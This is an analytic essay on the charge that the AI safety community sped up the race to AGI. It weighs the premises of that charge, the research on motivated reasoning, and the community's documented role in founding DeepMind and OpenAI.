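# How the AI safety community has answered the charge that it accelerated the race to AGI

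## The charge and what it has to prove

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, online forums and organisations that formed around the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It includes much of two overlapping movements: the rationalists, who gather around the forum LessWrong and study how to reason more accurately, and the effective altruists, who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. A critic in Reboot, an online technology magazine, describes a small, vocal group of AI practitioners and academics surrounded by a broader coalition of effective altruists. People from this network helped found and fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The charge is that they sped up the danger they set out to prevent.

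That danger begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Problem* on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. They expect AI to progress past the human level to superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, and they expect such systems to pursue the wrong goals. They write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Others in the community think this outcome is less likely but still worry about the AGI race, the competition between companies, and between countries, to build AGI first.

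The community's plan for avoiding the catastrophe is differential progress, which means advancing alignment research faster than capabilities research so that safety methods exist before the systems that need them. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, while capabilities research makes the systems able to do more. The plan therefore depends on the gap between when adequate safety methods arrive and when dangerous AI does. If a project brings the safety methods forward by one year and dangerous AI forward by two, it leaves the world a year less to spare, even though it has done real safety work.

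Researchers often cannot say whether a piece of work counts as alignment or capabilities. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. Its programmers intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with what they want. Researchers also disagree on how to count a project's benefits to alignment. A commenter on another forum post, *A note about differential technological development*, observed that most of the ways a project might help alignment lie in the future, so people can use them to argue for any conclusion. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers an informed guess, based more on intuition than measurement, that capabilities keep growing exponentially and alignment improves with them, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

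### Four premises

A critic who says that the community left the world worse off than if it had not acted is making the net-harm charge, and has to establish four things:

1. Contribution: people motivated by safety contributed to AI progress and to the race.
2. Counterfactual: without them, progress would have been slower or the race milder.
3. Speed: faster or more contested progress is worse.
4. Balance: the harm exceeds the good that the same people did.

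The charge holds only if all four premises are true. A critic who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it are true, should give the whole charge about a 41% chance. People can agree on nearly every fact about OpenAI's early years and still disagree about whether the charge holds.

Contribution is the best supported of the four premises. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, draws on his years at DeepMind and OpenAI to argue that at all three companies, people who called themselves alignment researchers first scaled up language models and then trained them on human judgements of their answers. Those steps led to the modern chatbot. But the premise is about particular people, and accusers sometimes name the wrong ones. Sebastian Mallaby, in *The Infinity Machine*, lists the researcher Paul Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling of OpenAI's early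 model GPT-2, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it. People can also contribute through ideas alone. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recalls that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk in 2014, and that Musk then set out to build AGI himself.

To prove net harm, critics have to show that the AI safety community's actions changed the outcome, as well as that it took part. This counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without those actions, is the weakest part of the charge, and even the accusers disagree about it. In 2023 a commenter under Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside, the AI Safety community has created the AGI race." But "created" is itself a claim about what would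 have happened otherwise. henryaj, an effective altruist for more than ten years, is more careful. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* calls two of the community's discoveries essential to building dangerous AI, but admits that perhaps it would all have happened anyway. The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the giant models and the race to build them could have come only from OpenAI. Ngo quotes her at length but thinks she is wrong on this point, because she gives too little weight to the steady fall in the cost of computing.

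The charge also combines two claims that need separate evidence, that the safety community made the race fiercer and that it brought AGI closer. A new company might make the race fiercer without bringing AGI closer, and a published technique might bring AGI closer without adding a competitor.

Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) makes the classic argument for the speed premise. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can stop and check its work when it nears something dangerous. If it has a close rival, each team starts to fear that the other will release an unsafe system first. One team skips some safety steps to get ahead. The other, which trusts itself more than its rival, notices and hurries too. Because alignment is probably harder than capability, rushing harms safety work more.

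Hoffman's argument mainly concerned a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself faster than people can respond and they get only one chance to do it right. He allowed that if progress stays gradual even past the human level, there may be plenty of time to correct mistakes. Scott Alexander (2015) made the same distinction in *Should AI Be Open?*, published the month OpenAI launched. He thought sharing powerful AI widely made most sense if AI advanced slowly and people could easily control it. Anyone who now believes in a slow takeoff can therefore accept Hoffman's reasoning and still doubt that faster AI progress did much damage.

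Some critics would rather shift the burden of proof onto those who advance capabilities. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that pushing capabilities pays well and that one actor can do it without anyone else's consent. It concludes that arguments for doing so should have to be overwhelming, not just convincing. That is a sensible rule for someone deciding what to do next, but it proves less about past actions, because a person can act on a weak argument and do no harm.

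The balance premise requires weighing months or years of lost preparation against gains in safety research, public attention and influence inside the companies, and nobody knows how to do that. Often the same act produces both the loss and the gains. A commenter under Hoffman's post argued that people take AI safety far more seriously when the organisation proposing it also does great capabilities research, whereas MIRI had often struggled to get people to listen. If so, the benefit of OpenAI's safety work can't be separated from the harm done by its capabilities research.

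This charge is largely separate from the popular suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to sell their products. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) answers that suspicion with a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. It also points out that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This evidence clears the leaders of cynicism, but it makes the net-harm charge more awkward for them, because it is harder to see why people who sincerely feared AI went on to build it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a different complaint. Williams thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies to lead any effort to stop them, which someone could believe while also believing that the community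 never sped anything up.

### The judgement charge

Ngo makes a different accusation in the sequence of posts he began publishing in August 2026. He describes the rise of a culture he calls pragmatic alignment, whose members accepted almost any consequentialist argument for building AI systems or allying with AI companies, and almost never called out the misuse of such arguments. In his account, an individual who wants to have an impact can always find some possible future in which their preferred work helps on the margin. He thinks the group might have caught this, but its members feared criticising powerful people in public and gave one another the benefit of the doubt for years.

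Yet Ngo does not claim to know that accelerating AI was bad for the world on net, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he says he cannot do reliably. He is confident that anyone who keeps bringing about the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls pessimization, "can't be trusted with great power", and that neither can a community that leaves such people unchallenged. He wants individuals rather than a tribunal to act on this, by demanding honest public conversations about what went wrong and by choosing whom to work for and fund according to who is willing to have them.

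Ngo applies this judgement to current plans as well as past ones. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a LessWrong reply to him from the same month, quotes the four mistakes he thinks the community is still making: trying to get the US government to take AGI much more seriously, doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, trusting Anthropic as it once trusted OpenAI, and giving up clear thinking about politics to fit in.

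To prove this charge, Ngo needs the contribution premise. He must also show that the people concerned stated an aim and achieved the opposite, and that this was a pattern rather than a single piece of bad luck. He does not need the balance premise, because he only has to show that, when they acted, these people believed faster progress was worse, not that it actually was.

The charge still depends on part of the counterfactual premise, because nobody produces an outcome that would have arrived unchanged without them. Ngo answers that when OpenAI's staff told themselves someone else would release a chatbot, that someone was most likely another group of researchers who also professed to care about alignment and were telling themselves the same thing, so each group may have been replaceable while all of them together were not. This is a good point about DeepMind and Anthropic. It is a weaker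 reply to the commenters who told Hoffman in 2017 that Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were older than OpenAI and equally serious contenders. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the Facebook laboratory, never accepted the community's arguments.

The word "stated" also matters a good deal, because a person who never undertook to hold capabilities back has not done the opposite of what they said. Ngo himself reports that differential progress does not seem to have guided MIRI's choices much, and that Anthropic's staff justify their work sometimes as alignment and sometimes as a way to beat OpenAI or China. The judgement charge therefore has to be made against each person separately, and it fits some of the accused much better than others.

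The charge also depends on something better having been possible. In *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, the writer imagines a political battle inside a laboratory that safety-minded staff can win only if they make up half the workforce, but they make up 5%. Losing would be little evidence of poor judgement on their part. The same writer grants that trusting Anthropic could be a mistake if the community had a different plan, but cannot find one. A defender might add that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment. Any group working on both would then have made more progress on capabilities, though Ngo would reply that nobody had to work on both.

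The two charges rest on different premises, so an answer to one can leave the other unanswered. If historians proved that Google would have released a chatbot as good as ChatGPT in the same month, the charge that ChatGPT's makers did net harm would be much weaker, but they could still be charged with acting on reasoning they had no good grounds to trust. A surgeon who takes off the wrong leg, and by luck removes an undiscovered tumour with it, has done net good but is still at fault. Conversely, people can reason honestly from the evidence they have, choose the best option open to them, and leave the world worse off.

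### Who has made it, and in which version

Alexander's December 2015 essay was more a warning than an accusation. The accusation came in April 2017, when Hoffman made the net-harm charge in two forms. He argued that if the work at OpenAI and DeepMind was relevant to superintelligence, OpenAI was feeding an arms race. If it was not, which he then thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talent away from the organisations that worked on the real problem. Later events have fit the first form better. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also made the charge, saying that OpenAI's launch had wrecked humanity's chances of survival.

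Such criticism was rare before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Ngo found only a handful of public discussions, including a post by the researcher Adam Shimi. When he reread it, he saw that he had once downvoted it, he thinks because he feared alienating OpenAI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credited Yudkowsky with having done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman thus accepted the contribution premise, though he did not regard acceleration as a harm. In 2024 the philosopher Émile Torres, writing with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, blamed the community's ideology for driving the race. Hao's book, which stresses the counterfactual premise, came out in 2025. The same year Remmelt Ellen, a critic from inside the community, accused Anthropic's founders of having acted as accelerationists from the start. henryaj wrote his more hesitant version of the charge in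 the summer of 2026. Weeks later, Ngo published his sequence, which shifted the argument from harm to trust.

The replies differ in which premise they dispute. Some of the accused dispute the contribution, saying that their research mattered little to the products. If they are right, that answers both charges. Others deny the counterfactual premise, saying that someone else would have done the same work. Those who deny the speed premise argue that early progress used up slack, such as spare computing power, that would otherwise have allowed a more sudden and dangerous leap later. Whether this also answers Ngo depends on when they came to believe it. Defenders who point to the safety research, or to the value of having cautious people at the frontier, deny the balance premise. They could be entirely right about that and still not have answered the judgement charge.

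## What counts as motivated reasoning and how to recognise it

Many of the people who give these replies would lose something if they were wrong, such as shares in a company or the belief that they have spent ten years making the world safer. Critics therefore often attack the person rather than the reply. In *What just happened?*, Ngo accuses people inside the AGI companies of "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without their work. Psychologists have argued for decades about how to tell whether such an accusation is true.

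### Reasoning towards a conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) defines a motive as any wish about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. In everyday use, and in the argument about AI, "motivated reasoning" means reasoning with a directional goal.

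In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach it only if they succeed. Their wish distorts the search for evidence. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures, and everything she recalls may be true. She feels objective, and doesn't notice that with a different wish she would have recalled different facts and perhaps justified the opposite conclusion.

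If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning should have the most effect where there is least evidence. Papers and employment records limit what anyone can say about who contributed to AI progress. But there is no record of what would have happened without OpenAI, so both accusers and accused have far more freedom when they argue about the counterfactual and balance premises.

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people reasoned more carefully when told they would have to justify their judgements to others, but only if they were told before seeing the evidence. Telling them afterwards made no difference, even if they had not yet given their judgement. This is one reason to give more weight to a standard someone announced before acting than to an explanation offered years later.

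Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that an ordinary citizen's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, but a citizen whose opinion offends friends and colleagues can lose their trust, or even lose work. It can therefore make sense for each person to believe what the group believes, even if this harms the group as a whole.

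This explanation only partly fits the AI safety community. Its members often depend on one another for jobs, funding and friendship, so they have a lot to lose by dissenting. But someone who decides whether to train a larger model does affect the danger, and would suffer from a mistake along with everyone else. A junior employee who thinks the company would carry on the same without him is closer to Kahan's citizen.

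Observers can easily confuse motivated reasoning with lying, ordinary error or honest disagreement. Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes what he says, because he has persuaded himself first. His errors tend to favour what he wants, while ordinary errors can fall in any direction. Honest disagreement can arise when people have seen different evidence or started from different beliefs, for example about whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

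These can also occur together. Ngo came to think that Sam Altman had lied about his motives when he argued that rushing towards AGI would help safety. Ngo describes himself as "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value, which is a different fault from lying. People can also repeat a line without believing it. A commenter on *What just happened?* who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that researchers had guidance to call talk of existential risk unhelpful alarmism when asked about it. A researcher who followed that guidance may still have been worried about the risk.

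### What the experiments found

Kahan and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to this bias. They measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then gave them a table of invented results to interpret. Some saw a trial of a skin cream, and others saw a comparison of cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The researchers could make the same numbers support either conclusion by swapping the column headings.

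*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) gives an example of a table that is easy to misread. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in about 75% of them and about 84% of the others. A reader in a hurry can conclude that gun control failed because 223 is the biggest number in the table.

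Overall, 59% of Kahan and colleagues' subjects chose the wrong answer. When the table was about skin cream, politics made no meaningful difference, and 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. When it was about guns, only 57% of that tenth did. With the gun table, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their politics than if it contradicted their politics. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. The researchers attribute this to numerate people stopping at their first impression when they liked it and doing the harder calculation when they didn't.

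Two later studies failed to reproduce the part of this result that seems to show clever people are better at fooling themselves. The original difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 746 Western Europeans, using immigration policy as the topic, and found the political bias again but no greater polarisation among the highly numerate. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which followed a plan fixed before data collection, also failed to reproduce the effect of numeracy.

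Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a large sample chosen to represent the American public on five contentious issues. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and more numerate people did better whether or not it suited theirs. The bias doesn't always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) reports that, among 1,114 people tested on subjects such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

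Kunda recounts a more fundamental objection from the 1970s, when critics argued that people's existing beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime should be surprised by a table that suggests otherwise, and it's sensible to check surprising results more carefully. That person would make the same errors as a motivated reasoner without wanting either conclusion to be true.

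Kahan and colleagues' own data contain a hint of this. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that a gun ban increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this gap. They suggested that many people on both sides already expected such bans to fail. Stagnaro and colleagues took prior beliefs into account and still found that people did better on results that suited their politics, which is fairly good evidence that the bias is real. But that evidence comes from thousands of people reading a table, and we can infer little from it about whether a particular researcher at Anthropic is fooling himself.

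The same difficulty arises with AI companies. People who thought that safety-minded researchers should build frontier models, the most capable ones, were more likely to take jobs building them. Their salaries and beliefs would therefore be correlated even if no salary had ever changed anyone's mind. To find out whether any had, we would need to know what people thought before and after their circumstances changed, and there is little evidence of this beyond their own accounts.

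### What insiders report about themselves

Ngo's downvote of Adam Shimi's post is the most useful piece of this testimony, because the vote is on record and so the evidence doesn't depend wholly on his memory. It was a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one on LessWrong, and in *What just happened?* he writes of his horror at "how sycophantic my past self was". That account of his motive is a later reconstruction, and it fits the story he now tells about the community. Still, it reflects badly on him, and he makes other such admissions, including that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

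Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied that Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to behave better. At a retreat in early 2023, Kulveit's group discussed several ways to get better results from language models, such as letting them write down intermediate thoughts. The group saw these as easy ways to advance capabilities, wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. It got almost no credit for this, and for the next few years it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Kulveit thinks the group might have become larger, richer and better known if it had pursued those ideas.

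John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered that Kulveit's comment was true but "missing a mood". He wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but would much rather not die. He thinks the choice is obvious to anyone who keeps the consequences in view, and that someone who weighs it without that feeling is probably looking for an excuse.

Kulveit thought few people see themselves as choosing to help kill everyone for money. In his account, money and status create an "epistemic distortion field", in which people's beliefs shift until the rewarding job seems harmless or even helpful. He added that high intelligence doesn't protect people, because it helps them produce smarter justifications. Stagnaro and colleagues' results only partly support this claim, because numerate people in their study showed about as much bias as others but still got more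 answers right.

Wentworth agreed that Kulveit had described most people accurately. He protects himself by habitually treating any pull towards conventional status as a trap, though he suspects that most people have to learn this through painful experience. Kulveit said he knew perhaps tens of people who could sensibly let their fear of AI outweigh such rewards. He would rather change the rewards than rely on sacrifice, which he thinks often requires one part of the mind to rule the rest like a dictator.

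None of this measures how many people changed their beliefs for money, and each speaker's account reflects rather well on him. Kulveit also pointed out that people read Ngo partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo accepted this, and said that the money and prestige he got from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends.

### Five tests

A speaker's motive is a reason to rely less on claims we have to take on his word, but not a reason to reject an argument we can check ourselves. A dentist who says that a tooth needs a crown will earn money by fitting it, but the tooth may still need one. A patient who can read the X-ray should look at it, and one who can't should ask a dentist who won't be doing the work. Many defences of the AGI companies, and many attacks on them, depend on estimates we have to take on the speaker's word, such as what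 a competitor would have done.

Five questions can help to tell a reply that deals with the evidence from one that mainly protects the person giving it:

1. Does the speaker use one baseline for harms and benefits?
2. Does the speaker give a size for the effect?
3. Does the speaker name anything that would change his or her mind?
4. Would the speaker accept the same argument from a rival?
5. If the speaker stated a condition and it later failed, did he or she update?

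A company would fail the baseline test if it said that its chatbot did no harm because a competitor would have released one anyway, but claimed full credit for its safety research. The same researchers might have done the same work if the competitor had released first. A commenter under *What just happened?* called this "a kind of accounting fraud", and another replied that counterfactual accounting applies in both directions. A critic makes the same mistake in reverse by blaming a company for every month of acceleration while assuming that its safety research would have happened anyway. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how people can supervise AI systems, noted a related bias: people looking back tend to overrate action because its effects are easier to see than those of inaction.

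Even a very rough estimate of size, such as "between two weeks and six months", can be compared with something else in a way that "it accelerated AI" cannot. One commenter thanked Ngo for starting the accounting but hoped that someone would repeat it with "numbers instead of just vibes". Sometimes nobody can give an honest number, and then nobody should be confident about whether the harms outweigh the benefits. Ngo passes in this limited sense, because he declines to say whether acceleration did net harm.

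Marks does well on the third test. He conceded that he would have made many of the same choices as Paul Christiano, and that if those choices had made things worse he should change what he does. He then asked for a more careful account of the benefits, which he thought Ngo had assumed to be almost nil. Ngo answered that this would require evaluating counterfactuals that he doesn't think anyone can assess reliably. So Marks named a condition, but Ngo, who was trying to persuade him, thinks nobody can reliably check whether it holds, and a condition like that is unlikely to change anyone's career.

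Marks also applied a version of the rival test to himself. He reasoned that if he would be glad for every AI company to read his research, he probably wasn't doing it to put Anthropic ahead. He admitted that he had recently been publishing less, which he called "maybe a bad sign". One of several reasons he gave was that he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win commercially or worry about speeding up competitors.

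The fifth test requires a record of what someone said beforehand, which is why Ngo wants people to state publicly the beliefs their decisions depend on. Ngo has done an easier version of the same thing by correcting a factual claim. He had written that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was unwilling to hold back even an influential paper on scaling, but retracted this after seeing further evidence.

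An honest person can fail these tests through haste or lack of data, and a skilled rationaliser can pass some of them by inventing a number. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning, but the evidence is stronger when someone fails several tests and each failure favours what that person had already done.

### The accusers' motives

Accusers have motives too, and in September 2026 some of these were commercial. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI, and many attacks on safety advocates followed. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". He traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry. One of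 the industry ties was to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of those groups. He argues that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign applies to the accusers as much as to their targets.

The Trump administration had its own reasons to attack effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report that it feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI shares had lifted. In their account, the attacks became a way to discredit wider concern about AI before that concern led to legislation.

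Johnston searched for accounts that were promoting these attacks, so his figures can't show what share of all criticism came from industry. He also found critics with no known industry ties, and he grants that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. Even where a critic has industry ties, they don't show whether the criticism is correct. One of the nine lines of attack he identifies is that existing liability laws can do what new regulation would, and the strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether a venture capitalist or a law professor makes it.

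The attackers made the same mistake about their targets. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) complains that the head of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has advocated open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. Neither fact shows whether METR's evaluations are any good. Matthew Petti's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, is more mixed. Petti describes the fear of superintelligence as almost religious, which is a comment on the people who hold it. But he also argues that the regulation the movement wants would leave AI in the hands of a monopoly and deprive the public of technology to defend itself. Defenders have to answer those claims because they concern the regulation's consequences.

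Most of this backlash has little to do with the charge that the community accelerated AI, because the industry-linked accounts mainly objected that safety advocates would slow it down. People who do make the charge, like Ngo, have different motives. He thinks agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to be an agent, is doing very well, and research he favours stands to gain if mainstream alignment research loses its reputation. Marks, whose field would lose, told him he had a "warped view" of robust science. We can't determine who is right from what either of them stands to gain or lose.

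### Sincerity is a different question

Alexander's essay argues against three versions of the corporate-plot theory: that the warnings advertise the products' power, that they distract from present harms, and that they would lead to rules that shut out smaller competitors. He cites his survey of researchers and people who gave up money to raise the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

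He also shows that Amodei's fears predated his career in AI. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei debated at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

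All this answers a different accusation from the net-harm charge. If anything, it supports the contribution premise, because Amodei later led the scaling of OpenAI's language models. It also supports Ngo's judgement charge, because it shows that Amodei had named the danger of a race before he led that work.

A motivated reasoner is sincere by definition, so someone's sincerity doesn't show that he reasoned well. Amodei believed that AI is dangerous before there was any reward for believing it. His belief that he should help build it is separate and needs its own evidence. Alexander's best argument about the danger is that researchers without a company to promote are just as worried as those who have one. One could test the second belief similarly, by asking whether well-informed people with no shares or job at stake also think that those who fear AI should build the most capable models.

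## Helping to found the companies and spreading the idea of AGI

Before anyone in the AI safety community scaled up a language model, its members were introducing founders to investors, giving money, and writing books that made powerful people think about AGI. Critics count all of this as part of the community's contribution to the race. Grant pages, emails and court papers from the time document some of the links. Others rest on what a participant remembered years later, and a few are inferred from the order of events.

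### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, came from the community's early circle. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and was an early commenter on LessWrong, and Ngo credits him with coining the term AGI. In 2010 he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis needed money for a company that would try to build AGI, an aim most academics scoffed at. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel at an event, probably that year's Singularity Summit, that Thiel had organised with MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. The Summit was the institute's annual conference.

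The evidence for this introduction comes from the recollections of people on both sides of it. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for *The Infinity Machine*, writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot" because Yudkowsky had never recommended a company in the six or so years Thiel had known him. Legg remembers Yudkowsky saying that these were some of the smartest people in AI. Ngo suspects this is a summary rather than Yudkowsky's exact words, but neither Thiel nor Legg has an obvious reason to exaggerate Yudkowsky's part.

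Luke Nosek, Thiel's colleague at the investment firm Founders Fund, did more than Thiel to bring about the firm's first investment in DeepMind. According to *Book review*, an essay on Mallaby's history, Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, but by late 2012 he had given up investing more because it was too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, partly because Hassabis disliked spending time raising money. Yudkowsky's introduction therefore came when few investors would have listened to a pitch about AGI, and it would have mattered much less two years later.

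Critics also name Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. When one critic wrote that Tallinn and Thiel had funded DeepMind, Tallinn replied that this was "moderately misleading" because he had put nothing into the first round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The critic corrected the text. Tallinn disputed a fact and gave a number, which is rare among replies in this argument. By his account, he was a small early shareholder rather than one of the people who got DeepMind started.

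### OpenAI

The usual story of OpenAI's origins begins with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller with Bill Gates's endorsement on its cover. Goertzel, who traces Musk's wish to build AGI to this book, describes it as a repackaging of arguments that Yudkowsky and others had made for years. But some of the ideas passed from Bostrom to Yudkowsky. In December 1998, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality, and Bostrom disagreed. Establishing which of them originated an idea only moves the blame from one member of the community to another.

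In a 2023 interview with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, published as *Full Transcript*, Yudkowsky traced OpenAI to a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster. He recalled that Musk attended and that he himself had hoped powerful people were finally noticing the problem. "And what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI," he said. He didn't name the conference, but his date of 2015 fits the one that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from new technology, held in Puerto Rico that January. OpenAI launched eleven months later. Musk's attendance is a participant's memory, but the claim that the conference led to OpenAI is an inference, and Musk had other reasons to act.

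One of those reasons was Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Altman's first proposal to Musk, in 2015, was that someone other than Google should build AGI first. That November, in emails that OpenAI later published, Altman set out a plan for a non-profit with himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever on its board. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. Musk replied that he wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, and that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better.

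OpenAI published the emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, so it had a reason to choose ones that supported its case. But nobody wrote them in 2015 with the current argument about the safety community's role in the AGI race in mind, and they are good evidence that the founders had absorbed the community's fear of dangerous AI.

Court papers from *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its charitable purpose, document the rivalry as well as the fear. Hassabis used Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* to challenge Musk over the plan to make AGI open. Sutskever wrote in 2016 that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. In a conversation that Greg Brockman recorded in his journal in 2017, Brockman joked that they would soon remember the days when DeepMind was their only enemy. Musk answered that he didn't want to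 "pave road to hell with good intentions", and Sutskever said that they shouldn't create AGI before making it act in people's best interests.

These notes support the claim that OpenAI's founders thought of themselves as racing DeepMind within two years of the launch. They also make it hard to argue that nobody had warned the founders, because Hassabis had shown Musk a rationalist's warning. They don't show that the community wanted OpenAI to exist. Someone who was in AI-risk circles when the founders were planning OpenAI recalled on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, that starting such a laboratory was one option people in those circles were considering, although "the most careful thinkers were against it". If that memory is right, the community was divided over the idea when Musk and Altman acted on it, but had not ruled it out.

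### The Open Philanthropy grant

The best-documented payment came when OpenAI was already fifteen months old. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, announced a grant of $30 million, paid in equal parts over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the company's safety and governance work with one other board member. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recorded the same terms. Open Philanthropy got no shares in return.

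OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a partnership, although it noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. It therefore knew that OpenAI could spend the money on capabilities research.

Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended mainly on the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario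 and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy listed Alexander's essay among its sources, so it had seen the argument that OpenAI could make things worse. It wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely but no longer knew of any clear disagreement. In its published reasoning, it didn't discuss whether $30 million would bring AGI sooner or intensify the race.

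Seven months later MIRI received $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017), an eighth of what OpenAI got. Ngo thinks prestige explains the difference. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and later wrote that the most important fact about MIRI, for him, had been its lack of impressive endorsements. Ngo argues that Karnofsky should have learned from those lost years to trust the people who had been right, but that he gave most of the money to prestigious institutions instead.

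One reader of Ngo's sequence objected that MIRI's strategy was no better. Around 2013, MIRI planned to have a small team build an AI that would improve itself, and the reader could find no clear retraction until much later. He also remembered a former employee telling him that MIRI was still recruiting for a serious push towards AGI some time after 2016. When Ngo asked for a source, the reader offered only this recollection and the older plan. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was theory, and the theory never got far enough for anyone to build anything. This is a fair distinction between outcomes, but a weaker defence of MIRI's judgement, since MIRI also hoped to build the kind of AI it feared.

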